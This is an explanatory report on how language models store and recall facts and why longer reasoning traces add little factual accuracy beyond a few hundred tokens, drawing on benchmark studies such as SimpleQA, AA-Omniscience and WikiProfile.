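# Why longer reasoning adds little to factual recall in language models

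## How a model stores facts, reasons and is scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. Since 2024 developers have also offered reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. This has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. It also often helps a good deal on questions that ask only for a fact, such as a birthday or the winner of a prize, but accuracy on these mostly levels off once the working runs past a few hundred tokens.

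The difference matters for compute caps, which limit the computation a deployed model may use on an answer or task. Would such a cap reduce a model's ability in mathematics and code without affecting its knowledge of facts?

### Weights and a single pass

A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. During training, an algorithm runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and, in a reasoning model, to write useful intermediate steps before answering. The weights then stay fixed, so neither a user's question nor anything the model writes while answering changes them. Parametric knowledge is the set of facts that a model can produce from these weights alone, without a search engine or a supplied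 document. A closed-book question is one that the model must answer without such sources.

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it when given text like that in which the fact first appeared, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. Recall also requires the model to produce the fact when the question is reworded or reversed. A model may correctly state that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

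A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input to the probabilities for the next token. One pass can produce a single-token answer, and researchers have worked out a fair amount about what happens during that pass.

### How a transformer looks up a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer every input token has a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates these vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each vector separately. Both add their output to what is already there, so a token's vector after layer *l* is

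x(*l*) = x(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + m(*l*),

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. The last token's vector, after the last layer, yields the probabilities for the next token.

The classic account of factual lookup, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, two models that are now old and small. It used about 1,200 sentences per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model had to complete with "Apple". To find the layers where information reached the last token, Geva and colleagues stopped that token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") over a window of several layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer dropped. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the sentence lowered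 it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers.

From this and further interventions, they inferred a sequence of steps. In the early layers, mainly through the MLPs, the vector at the subject's last token fills up with attributes of the subject. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the last token of the sentence. In the upper layers, attention at that token extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector. When the subject's vector for "Iron Man" in GPT-2 was translated back into words, the results included *Marvel*, *Ultron*, *armor* and *Stark*. At its peak, nearly half of the 50 top-ranked words also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example that follows the same pattern. The network combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature, that feature's weights bring up *plays basketball*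 and *Chicago Bulls player*, and attention carries these to the position where the model predicts the next word.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the older tests on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* GPT and LLaMA models relied on early MLP layers, as expected, but models built on Alibaba's Qwen relied more on early attention, and so did a small Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen finding is less certain than the GPT one, because two of the tests disagreed about the Qwen models until the researchers used a stronger way of switching components off.

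Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how early the subject's vector contains enough information for the model to recall a fact. They froze the vector at a given layer, fed the frozen version to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. On average this was about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Several layers, often with gaps between them, had to process the vector before that point, and for about 80% of the facts the search also found another set of layers that was sufficient. They therefore reject the idea that a fact is stored in one particular MLP layer. It remains unclear whether a model ever uses these alternative sets of layers in ordinary operation.

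All three experimental teams kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their results describe lookup when it works and give little evidence about why it fails. Still, none of the steps they describe requires written reasoning. When a model does write out its reasoning, it runs the same weights again on the longer text after each new token. The reasoning can change the input to the lookup, but it doesn't change the facts stored in the weights.

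### Reasoning tokens and how to get more of them

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes for itself before its final answer, and its length is measured in reasoning tokens. Test-time scaling means spending more computation on a question after training, whether on a longer trace or on more sampled answers. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They varied the length of the trace in three ways because no single control exists for all the models.

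| Method | What the experimenter does | Models | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Picks a named level | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b | low, medium, high |
| | | Grok-3 mini | low, high |
| Thinking budget | Sets a number of tokens as a guide | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 |
| Budget forcing | Appends "Wait" when the model tries to stop | Three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | 0, 2, 4, 8 or 12 times |

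Zhao and colleagues took budget forcing from Muennighoff and colleagues. It suits models whose weights are public, because the experimenter needs to control the text as the model generates it.

These controls are not interchangeable. The same effort level produces different amounts of reasoning in different models. At low effort, GPT-5 wrote an average of 477 reasoning tokens per question on SimpleQA (a benchmark described below), while GPT-5 mini wrote 296. Graphs are therefore more useful when the horizontal axis shows the average number of tokens written. A small budget can also cut off a model's reasoning partway, as happened with Gemini 2.5 at 256 tokens, and part of any gain from a larger budget then comes from letting the model finish. Budget forcing, by contrast, makes a model continue past the point where it would have stopped.

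Another way to use more computation is to sample several answers to the same question and take a majority vote. Zhao and colleagues tried this with up to 15 samples, but their main experiments concern the length of a single reasoning trace.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Someone who reads that reasoning helps recall, and then that it does not, may be looking at two sound experiments that compared different things.

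The on/off comparison runs the same model, with identical weights, first without a trace and then with one. Calderon and colleagues did this for 13 models. For models with a built-in reasoning mode, they set effort or budget to zero for "off" and left it at the default for "on". GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 have no such mode, so "on" meant a prompt that asked for step-by-step working (chain-of-thought prompting). Zhao and colleagues also ran an on/off test on six models, but they used a low reasoning setting for "on". The size of an on/off gap therefore depends on how much reasoning the experimenters counted as "on".

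The finding that accuracy levels off comes from the more/less comparison, in which the model reasons in both conditions and only the length of the trace changes. Zhao and colleagues note that switching thinking on can still be worthwhile, but that the return on additional reasoning flattens. Their flat curves therefore don't prove that reasoning does nothing for recall, because testing that claim requires an on/off comparison.

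The trained/base comparison sets a reasoning model against the model its developer built it from. The extra training changed the weights, so a gap in accuracy may come from the trace, from the new weights, or from a new tendency to abstain (for example, by replying "I don't know"). Comparisons between products are even less controlled. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 42.7% of the paper's questions right and GPT-4o, without reasoning, got 38.2%. But o1-preview left 9.2% of the questions unattempted, against 1.0% for GPT-4o. The smaller pair showed no gain, with 8.1% for o1-mini and 8.6% for GPT-4o mini. Because the models in each pair may differ in much besides reasoning, these figures cannot settle what a longer trace does.

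### The question sets

Most of the evidence comes from three sets of short questions with short answers. Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built one of them, SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote each question to have a single answer that does not change over time. They kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong and a second annotator, working independently, gave the same answer as the first. After a third annotator checked 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

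In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report further problems with SimpleQA. It had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and dates made up almost a third of all answers. The team removed near-duplicates, rebalanced topics and answer types, checked conflicting sources and cut the set to 1,000 questions. A typical one asks for the full birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim (June 24, 1896). By the team's labels, only 3.7% of the questions seem to need reasoning, such as subtracting dates, and 7.3% need more than one step. SimpleQA Verified is close to a pure test of recall, so better inference can explain little of any gain on it from longer reasoning traces.

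*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions that reflect wide user interest. They read like search queries, such as "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song" (Tommy Morgan). Every answer must appear in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in their training text. A wrong answer is therefore less likely to mean that the fact was missing from training, though training on a fact does not guarantee that the weights store it.

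All three sets were filtered for difficulty. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues dropped every question that any of five open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) answered correctly. Scores on these sets therefore understate how often a model answers ordinary factual questions correctly. They are better for comparing one model with itself under different settings.

Zhao and colleagues add a fourth set, FRAMES, whose questions combine facts, such as "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" A model needs the year before it can find the album, and it can write the year down in its reasoning trace. Gains on FRAMES therefore reflect both recall and inference, which is mostly not true of gains on SimpleQA.

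### Scoring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A second language model usually grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer and marking it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, Wei and colleagues count a reply as incorrect if it names the right footballer and then tentatively adds a wrong one.

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 45 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 15. Its accuracy is 40%. Its answer rate, the share of questions it answers, is 85%. The hallucination ratio that Zhao and colleagues use is the share of all questions it answers incorrectly, here 45%.

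AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, has a measure with a confusingly similar name. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate as

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. Correct answers drop out of the denominator altogether. With no partially correct answers, the model above scores 45/(45 + 15), or 75%. The rate tells a user how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, which is a different matter from how often it is wrong.

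A much better model with 80 right, 15 wrong and 5 abstentions has a hallucination ratio of 15%, a third of the first model's, but its hallucination rate is 15/20, again 75%. Jackson and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Together, these figures mean that it answered about 49 in 100 questions wrong, though a reader could easily take the 81% to mean four in five.

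Differences in prompts also make models harder to compare. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". They dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused more than 80% of the questions when given it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini therefore received different instructions, so it is safer to look at how each model's hallucination ratio changes as its trace gets longer than to compare the two models' ratios.

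## Factual accuracy as reasoning gets longer

The most direct evidence on reasoning length comes from Zhao and colleagues, who first published their results in September 2025 and have since revised them with experiments run until March 2026. They drew 800 questions at random from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, and used all 824 questions in FRAMES. Each of the 14 models answered at several reasoning levels, without search or other tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The researchers compared 300 of its grades with human ones and found two disagreements, so grading errors probably can't explain a change of several points.

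Most of the models had instructions to answer only when sure, and an abstention lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer. A model can therefore gain accuracy either by recalling more facts or by abstaining less often on questions it could already answer. A graph of accuracy against length does not show which of these happened.

### More tokens, nearly the same accuracy

Longer reasoning improved accuracy little or not at all for most of the 14 models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three question sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points while its average trace nearly tripled in length. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points on FRAMES, the set that requires combining facts, when effort went from low to medium. High effort more than doubled the length of their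 traces again without further gains. Accuracy rose and fell with no clear trend among the five small open-weight models that Zhao and colleagues made reason longer by appending "Wait".

Google's Gemini 2.5 models were the clear exception. Both Flash and Pro gained over six points on SimpleQA as the thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but neither improved further at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues attributed the gain to the small budgets having cut the reasoning short. One FRAMES question asks who would have been Britain's prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the new birth year, 1958, but then answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, went through the prime ministers of the period and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

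Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their prompt had caused the plateau. It told the models to answer only when sure, so longer reasoning might have recovered more facts that the models then left out of their answers. If so, accuracy should rise with reasoning length once that instruction is removed. They removed it and retested four models on SimpleQA. Accuracy stayed nearly flat for GPT-5 and o3-mini and fluctuated for Qwen3-8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved as its average trace grew from 190 to 290 tokens, then got worse at 350. Accuracy was also mostly flat on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the exception.

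Another check uses a score that takes wrong answers into account as well as right ones. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* abstentions, the F-score is

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions. A wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an abstention, so a model cannot easily improve its score by guessing. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's F-score stayed at around 52% while its reasoning tokens increased tenfold. The Gemini 2.5 models' F-scores, however, rose by more than five points on SimpleQA and FRAMES.

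The paper's summary is a little more negative than its results. Zhao and colleagues count an improvement as consistent only if accuracy rises by more than two points between consecutive reasoning levels. By that standard, gpt-oss-20b shows no consistent trend, even though it gained three to five points on FRAMES at one step. "No consistent trend" therefore covers both models that never improved and models that improved once and then stopped. That distinction matters because many models improve sharply when they go from no reasoning to a little.

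### Switching reasoning on

Zhao and colleagues tested six of the models on SimpleQA and FRAMES with reasoning on and off. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, "off" meant minimal effort, at which the models wrote no reasoning tokens on average. The accuracy and hallucination figures below are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Questions | Average reasoning tokens when on | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Hallucination ratio, off | Hallucination ratio, on |
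|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 477 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| | FRAMES | 675 | 14.6 | 64.9 | 10.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | SimpleQA | 296 | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| | FRAMES | 425 | 22.0 | 47.1 | 61.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 192 | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| | FRAMES | 198 | 16.9 | 32.8 | 25.1 | 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SimpleQA | 534 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
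| | FRAMES | 653 | 50.4 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | 618 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |
| | FRAMES | 994 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 64.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | 469 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 |
| | FRAMES | 739 | 8.6 | 18.3 | 37.0 | 34.1 |

With reasoning, GPT-5 more than doubled its accuracy on SimpleQA, where few questions require inference, using fewer than 500 tokens. It also abstained on fewer questions, 44% instead of 55%, but this can't explain the whole gain, because its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 45% to 74%. We would expect this pattern if reasoning improved recall.

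Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nearly ten points on SimpleQA with reasoning, mostly because it answered more often. It attempted 42% of the questions without reasoning and 71% with it, while its accuracy on attempted questions hardly changed, from 30% to 32%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.9 points in a similar way, attempting more questions but answering a slightly smaller share of those correctly. The comparison is less direct for Claude because its prompt in reasoning mode gave it a token budget and told it to use all of it, while its prompt without reasoning did neither.

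The two Qwen models did not improve on SimpleQA. Qwen3-8B got about 30 of the 800 questions right without reasoning and about 26 with it, and these counts are too small for the difference to mean much. The simplest explanation is that models of this size have stored very few of the facts that SimpleQA asks for. Reasoning also made Qwen3-8B abstain far more often on SimpleQA, which cut its wrong answers by 47 percentage points but did not add any correct ones. On FRAMES, whose questions combine better-known facts, reasoning roughly doubled the accuracy of both models.

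### A jump followed by a plateau

Reasoning can improve a model's factual recall even if longer reasoning adds nothing further. Suppose A(*t*) is the model's accuracy when its average reasoning trace is *t* tokens long. An on/off comparison measures A(*t*₁) − A(0), where *t*₁ is some low or default amount of reasoning. A more/less comparison measures A(*t*₂) − A(*t*₁), where *t*₂ is larger. If accuracy rises steeply from *t* = 0 and levels off by *t*₁, the on/off gap will be large and the more/less gap will be close to zero.

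On SimpleQA, GPT-5's F-score rose 21.3 points over the first 477 tokens, or about 4.5 points per hundred tokens, then stayed the same with ten times as many tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved for longer. Its score rose from 12.6% with reasoning off to 22.4% with a budget of 256 tokens, and gained over six more points by 1,024 tokens before levelling off. Claude Sonnet 4 gained little even at first, so its curve is nearly flat throughout.

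Accuracy levels off at different reasoning lengths for different models and tests. For the models and questions that Zhao and colleagues studied, this happens after roughly a few hundred tokens. They suggest that a modest amount of reasoning is enough to retrieve a fact the model has stored, but that no amount can supply a fact it lacks. The evidence on how short reasoning helps retrieval comes from other experiments.

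### Effort settings on newer models

Most of the models in this experiment date from 2025. AA-Omniscience is more current because Artificial Analysis, the company behind it, where Jackson and colleagues work, keeps testing new models, often at several settings. Scores on its results page change over time. The table uses a version from about early March 2026, which includes GPT-5.3 Codex but not GPT-5.4, because it covers low settings as well as high ones. The table shows accuracy on all 6,000 questions, in percent, as Jackson and colleagues reported it. A dash means the page listed no result for that setting.

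| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.1 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 40.7 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 18.2 | – | 22.2 | 24.0 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.1 | – | – | 37.6 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.3 | – | 37.7 | – | 43.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | – | 47.1 | – | 55.9 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 15.7 | – | 21.5 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | 14.2 | – | 15.5 | – |
| Amazon Nova 2.0 Pro Preview | 16.1 | 22.1 | 22.0 | – | – |
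| Amazon Nova 2.0 Omni | 12.9 | 18.5 | 17.9 | – | – |
| Amazon Nova 2.0 Lite | 13.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | – | – |

GPT-5 follows the pattern from SimpleQA, though its accuracy does not level off completely. It gained 12.6 points between minimal and high effort, three quarters of that between minimal and low. The two larger Nova models gained about six points from a low setting and nothing more from a medium one.

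Some of the other rows fit this pattern less well. GPT-5.2 gained a further six points between medium and extra high, gpt-oss-120b gained six between low and high, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained nearly nine. These gains are too big to be noise on 6,000 questions, so accuracy tends to plateau after low effort but doesn't always.

Part of the explanation is again that the models answered more questions. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it does not get right. GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 60.6% at medium effort, so it was wrong on 0.606 × 62.3, or 37.7%, of the questions. At extra high effort it was wrong on 44.8%. Its right answers increased almost as much as its wrong ones, so its attempts were no more reliable, with about half correct at both settings.

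Longer reasoning did improve Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answers. By the same calculation, its attempts were right 51% of the time at low effort and 58% at high effort. How the low setting works is not public, but it may cut the model off early, as the smallest budgets did with Gemini 2.5. The type of question may also matter. AA-Omniscience covers fields such as law, health and software engineering, where a model can sometimes work towards an answer from related knowledge, which is rarely possible with a stranger's date of birth. Neither explanation has much direct evidence, and Gemini 3 Pro remains the best counterexample to a general plateau.

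For many other models, the March 2026 page from Jackson and colleagues has one result with reasoning and one without.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 22.9 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.2 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.5 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.3 | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.7 | 45.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.5 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.2 | 46.4 |
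| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.5 | 25.1 |

Switching reasoning on raised accuracy by five to eleven points for most of these models, but by about one point or less for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Opus 4.6 comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the run with reasoning also used a higher effort setting (max instead of high). Claude Sonnet 4 also had a small gain on SimpleQA.

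Gemini 2.5 Flash stands out because reasoning raised its score by almost ten points on SimpleQA but lowered it by over one point on AA-Omniscience. In the SimpleQA experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the model abstained on 58% of the questions without reasoning and answered more of them with it. On AA-Omniscience, reasoning reduced the share of questions to which the model gave a right or wrong answer from 95% to 78%. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose slightly with reasoning, from 30% to 32% on SimpleQA and from 28% to 32% on AA-Omniscience. Reasoning seems to have helped this model's recall a little on both tests, while changes in how often it answered moved its overall scores in opposite directions.

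### The highest settings in 2026

Developers have since added effort settings above high, which they call xhigh or max. In a copy of the AA-Omniscience page from about late April 2026, Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5 at xhigh and 56% at high. In a copy from about September 2026, they report 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 at max and 66% at xhigh. The later copy also scores GPT-6 Astra on the AA-Omniscience index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Astra scored 44 at high and 43 at xhigh.

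Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, corrected some and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores between the two versions. Scores can still be compared within version 1.1, where the pattern looks much the same. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 68% accuracy at max and 67% at xhigh. Claude Opus 5.5 is third on accuracy with 66% at xhigh, so it did no better at max, which the company also tested. Its net score, the new name for the index, was better at max because it gave fewer wrong answers.

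These one-point gaps are close to the limit of what the test can detect. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *N* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), or about 0.6 points for GPT-5.5 on the original 6,000 questions and 0.9 points for Fable 5.1 on the newer 3,000. Both effort settings are tested on the same questions, which reduces the error in the difference between them. But the published figures are rounded, so a gap between 57% and 56% could be anything from almost nothing to almost two points. GPT-5 at high effort also scored 39% in the original paper and 40.7% on the results page a few months later, a shift larger than most of the gaps at the top of the effort range. Any gain from high to xhigh is therefore probably small, and these results don't show that it is reliably one point.

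Accuracy has risen far more with newer models than with higher reasoning settings on the same model. When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), and the March 2026 page puts it at 41%. By September 2026 the best score on the benchmark was 67%. Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the gain. The Omniscience index rose by 14 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both at xhigh, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed this mostly to better knowledge. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens, 75 million against GPT-5.4's 120 million, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Those totals cover Artificial Analysis's whole test suite, so they don't show how much either model wrote on the factual questions alone. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-5.5 recalls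 more because it reasons for longer.

### Where the evidence is thin

The late-2026 comparisons cover only the top two settings of each model, where a plateau is most likely to appear. They don't show how much lower Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra would score at low effort or with reasoning off. The rows for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview suggest that the drop might be considerable for some recent models. Another model probably answered some of the questions in the Fable runs, since their labels mention a "fallback" and the label for the earlier Claude Fable 5 names Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

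The AA-Omniscience comparisons above also use effort labels, which correspond to different amounts of reasoning in different models. Zhao and colleagues measured the tokens each model wrote, so their curves are easier to interpret.

A related problem is that models often do not use their full thinking budgets. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an average of 534 on SimpleQA, even though its prompt included an instruction, in capital letters, to use them all. In the test without the instruction to abstain, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average trace grew only from 190 tokens to 350. A flat curve for these models partly reflects how little extra reasoning they did. OpenAI's models are a better test because their traces grew much longer. GPT-5 mini's traces, for example, went from about 300 tokens to about 3,300 on SimpleQA.

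Five of the 14 models are small open-weight models, but they provide less evidence than that number suggests. The two Qwen models among them get only 3% to 4% of SimpleQA questions right. On 800 questions, a rise from 3.3% to 4% would mean about six more correct answers, which random variation in sampling could easily produce. SimpleQA can therefore hardly detect any benefit from longer reasoning in those two models.

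Zhao and colleagues tested only questions with short answers, and they say that their results don't extend to open-ended writing. They also toned down their description of the limitations of test-time scaling on these tasks, from "fundamental" in the abstract they submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, to "important" in the revised paper.

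## How a short stretch of reasoning retrieves stored facts

When a model gets a fact wrong, an accuracy score does not show whether the model never stored the fact or failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues built a question set called WikiProfile to distinguish these cases, and used it to compare 13 models with reasoning on and off. They found that the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts in the set, so most of their errors were failures of recall, which a reasoning trace often corrected.

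### Encoded facts and known facts

WikiProfile has 2,150 facts, each with ten questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. In one, the model gets the opening of the band's Wikipedia page, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same text followed by a question about who the bassist was. Four more questions come without the text. Two ask for the bassist, once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday language, and two name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the four without the text.

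Each model answered every question eight times. If *c* of its answers were correct and *i* incorrect, the grade for the question is

g = *c* / (*c* + *i*).

Calderon and colleagues count a model as encoding a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, and as knowing the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions without the text. They set a lower standard for encoding because one successful reproduction is enough to show that the weights contain the fact. They always tested encoding with reasoning off, so that a model could not pass by working out the answer.

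Every fact then falls into one of five profiles, illustrated below with the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

| Profile | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Fails both encoding questions, and cannot answer the other four reliably with or without reasoning |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage about the gig, but fails at least one of the four questions with or without reasoning |
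| Direct recall | Completes the passage and answers all four questions without reasoning |
| Recall with reasoning | Completes the passage, but answers all four questions only with reasoning on |
| Inference without encoding | Cannot complete the passage, but answers with reasoning on, perhaps because it has stored that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club |

The next table shows the percentage of facts with each profile in eight of the models. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of encoded facts that the model could not recall directly but did recall with reasoning.

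| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Inference without encoding | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 26.9 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 0.5 | 42 |
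| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall about a third of them and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter. With reasoning, these failure rates fell to 12% and 11%. Those two figures are slightly too low, because a fact counts as recalled if the model knows it with or without reasoning, and models miss a few facts with reasoning that they recall without it.

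In Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model (1 billion weights) to 23% in the largest (27 billion), while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The smallest model had few recall failures only because it had stored so few facts. Larger models store more facts but do not necessarily get better at recalling them.

The test counts a fact as known only if the model can answer questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 knew 83% of its encoded facts when the questions ran in Wikipedia's direction and 74% when they were reversed, but only about 65% both ways. Someone who asks an ordinary question will therefore see fewer recall failures than the table suggests. The facts are also well documented. Calderon and colleagues took them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages because even small models were likely to have stored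 some of them. So the 95% to 98% does not show that GPT-5 has stored nearly all the facts people might ask about, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold for other kinds of text.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the questions and graded the answers, which might have favoured Google's models. The grading seems sound, since a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers. Bias in the choice of facts and questions is harder to rule out.

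### Which facts reasoning recovers

In models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. It recovered far fewer of the facts they had not encoded, which the paper reports as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The wider range fits the data better, since the table implies 19% for GPT-5 mini.

For the strongest models, the comparison with unencoded facts relies on very few cases. Gemini 3 Pro failed the encoding test on only about 40 facts and got roughly six of them right with reasoning. GPT-5 mini gives a better comparison because it failed the test on more than 350 facts. With reasoning, it recovered 52% of the encoded facts it could not recall directly and 19% of the unencoded ones.

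Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had encoded, against 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which cut the gap from 21 points to 12.5. For this model and this set of facts, most of the difficulty with rare facts lay in recall rather than in a lack of storage capacity, which researchers had often blamed.

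Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer when given B and asked for A, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 9 percentage points fewer of its encoded facts on reversed questions than on direct ones. Reasoning added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which shrank the gap to 2 points.

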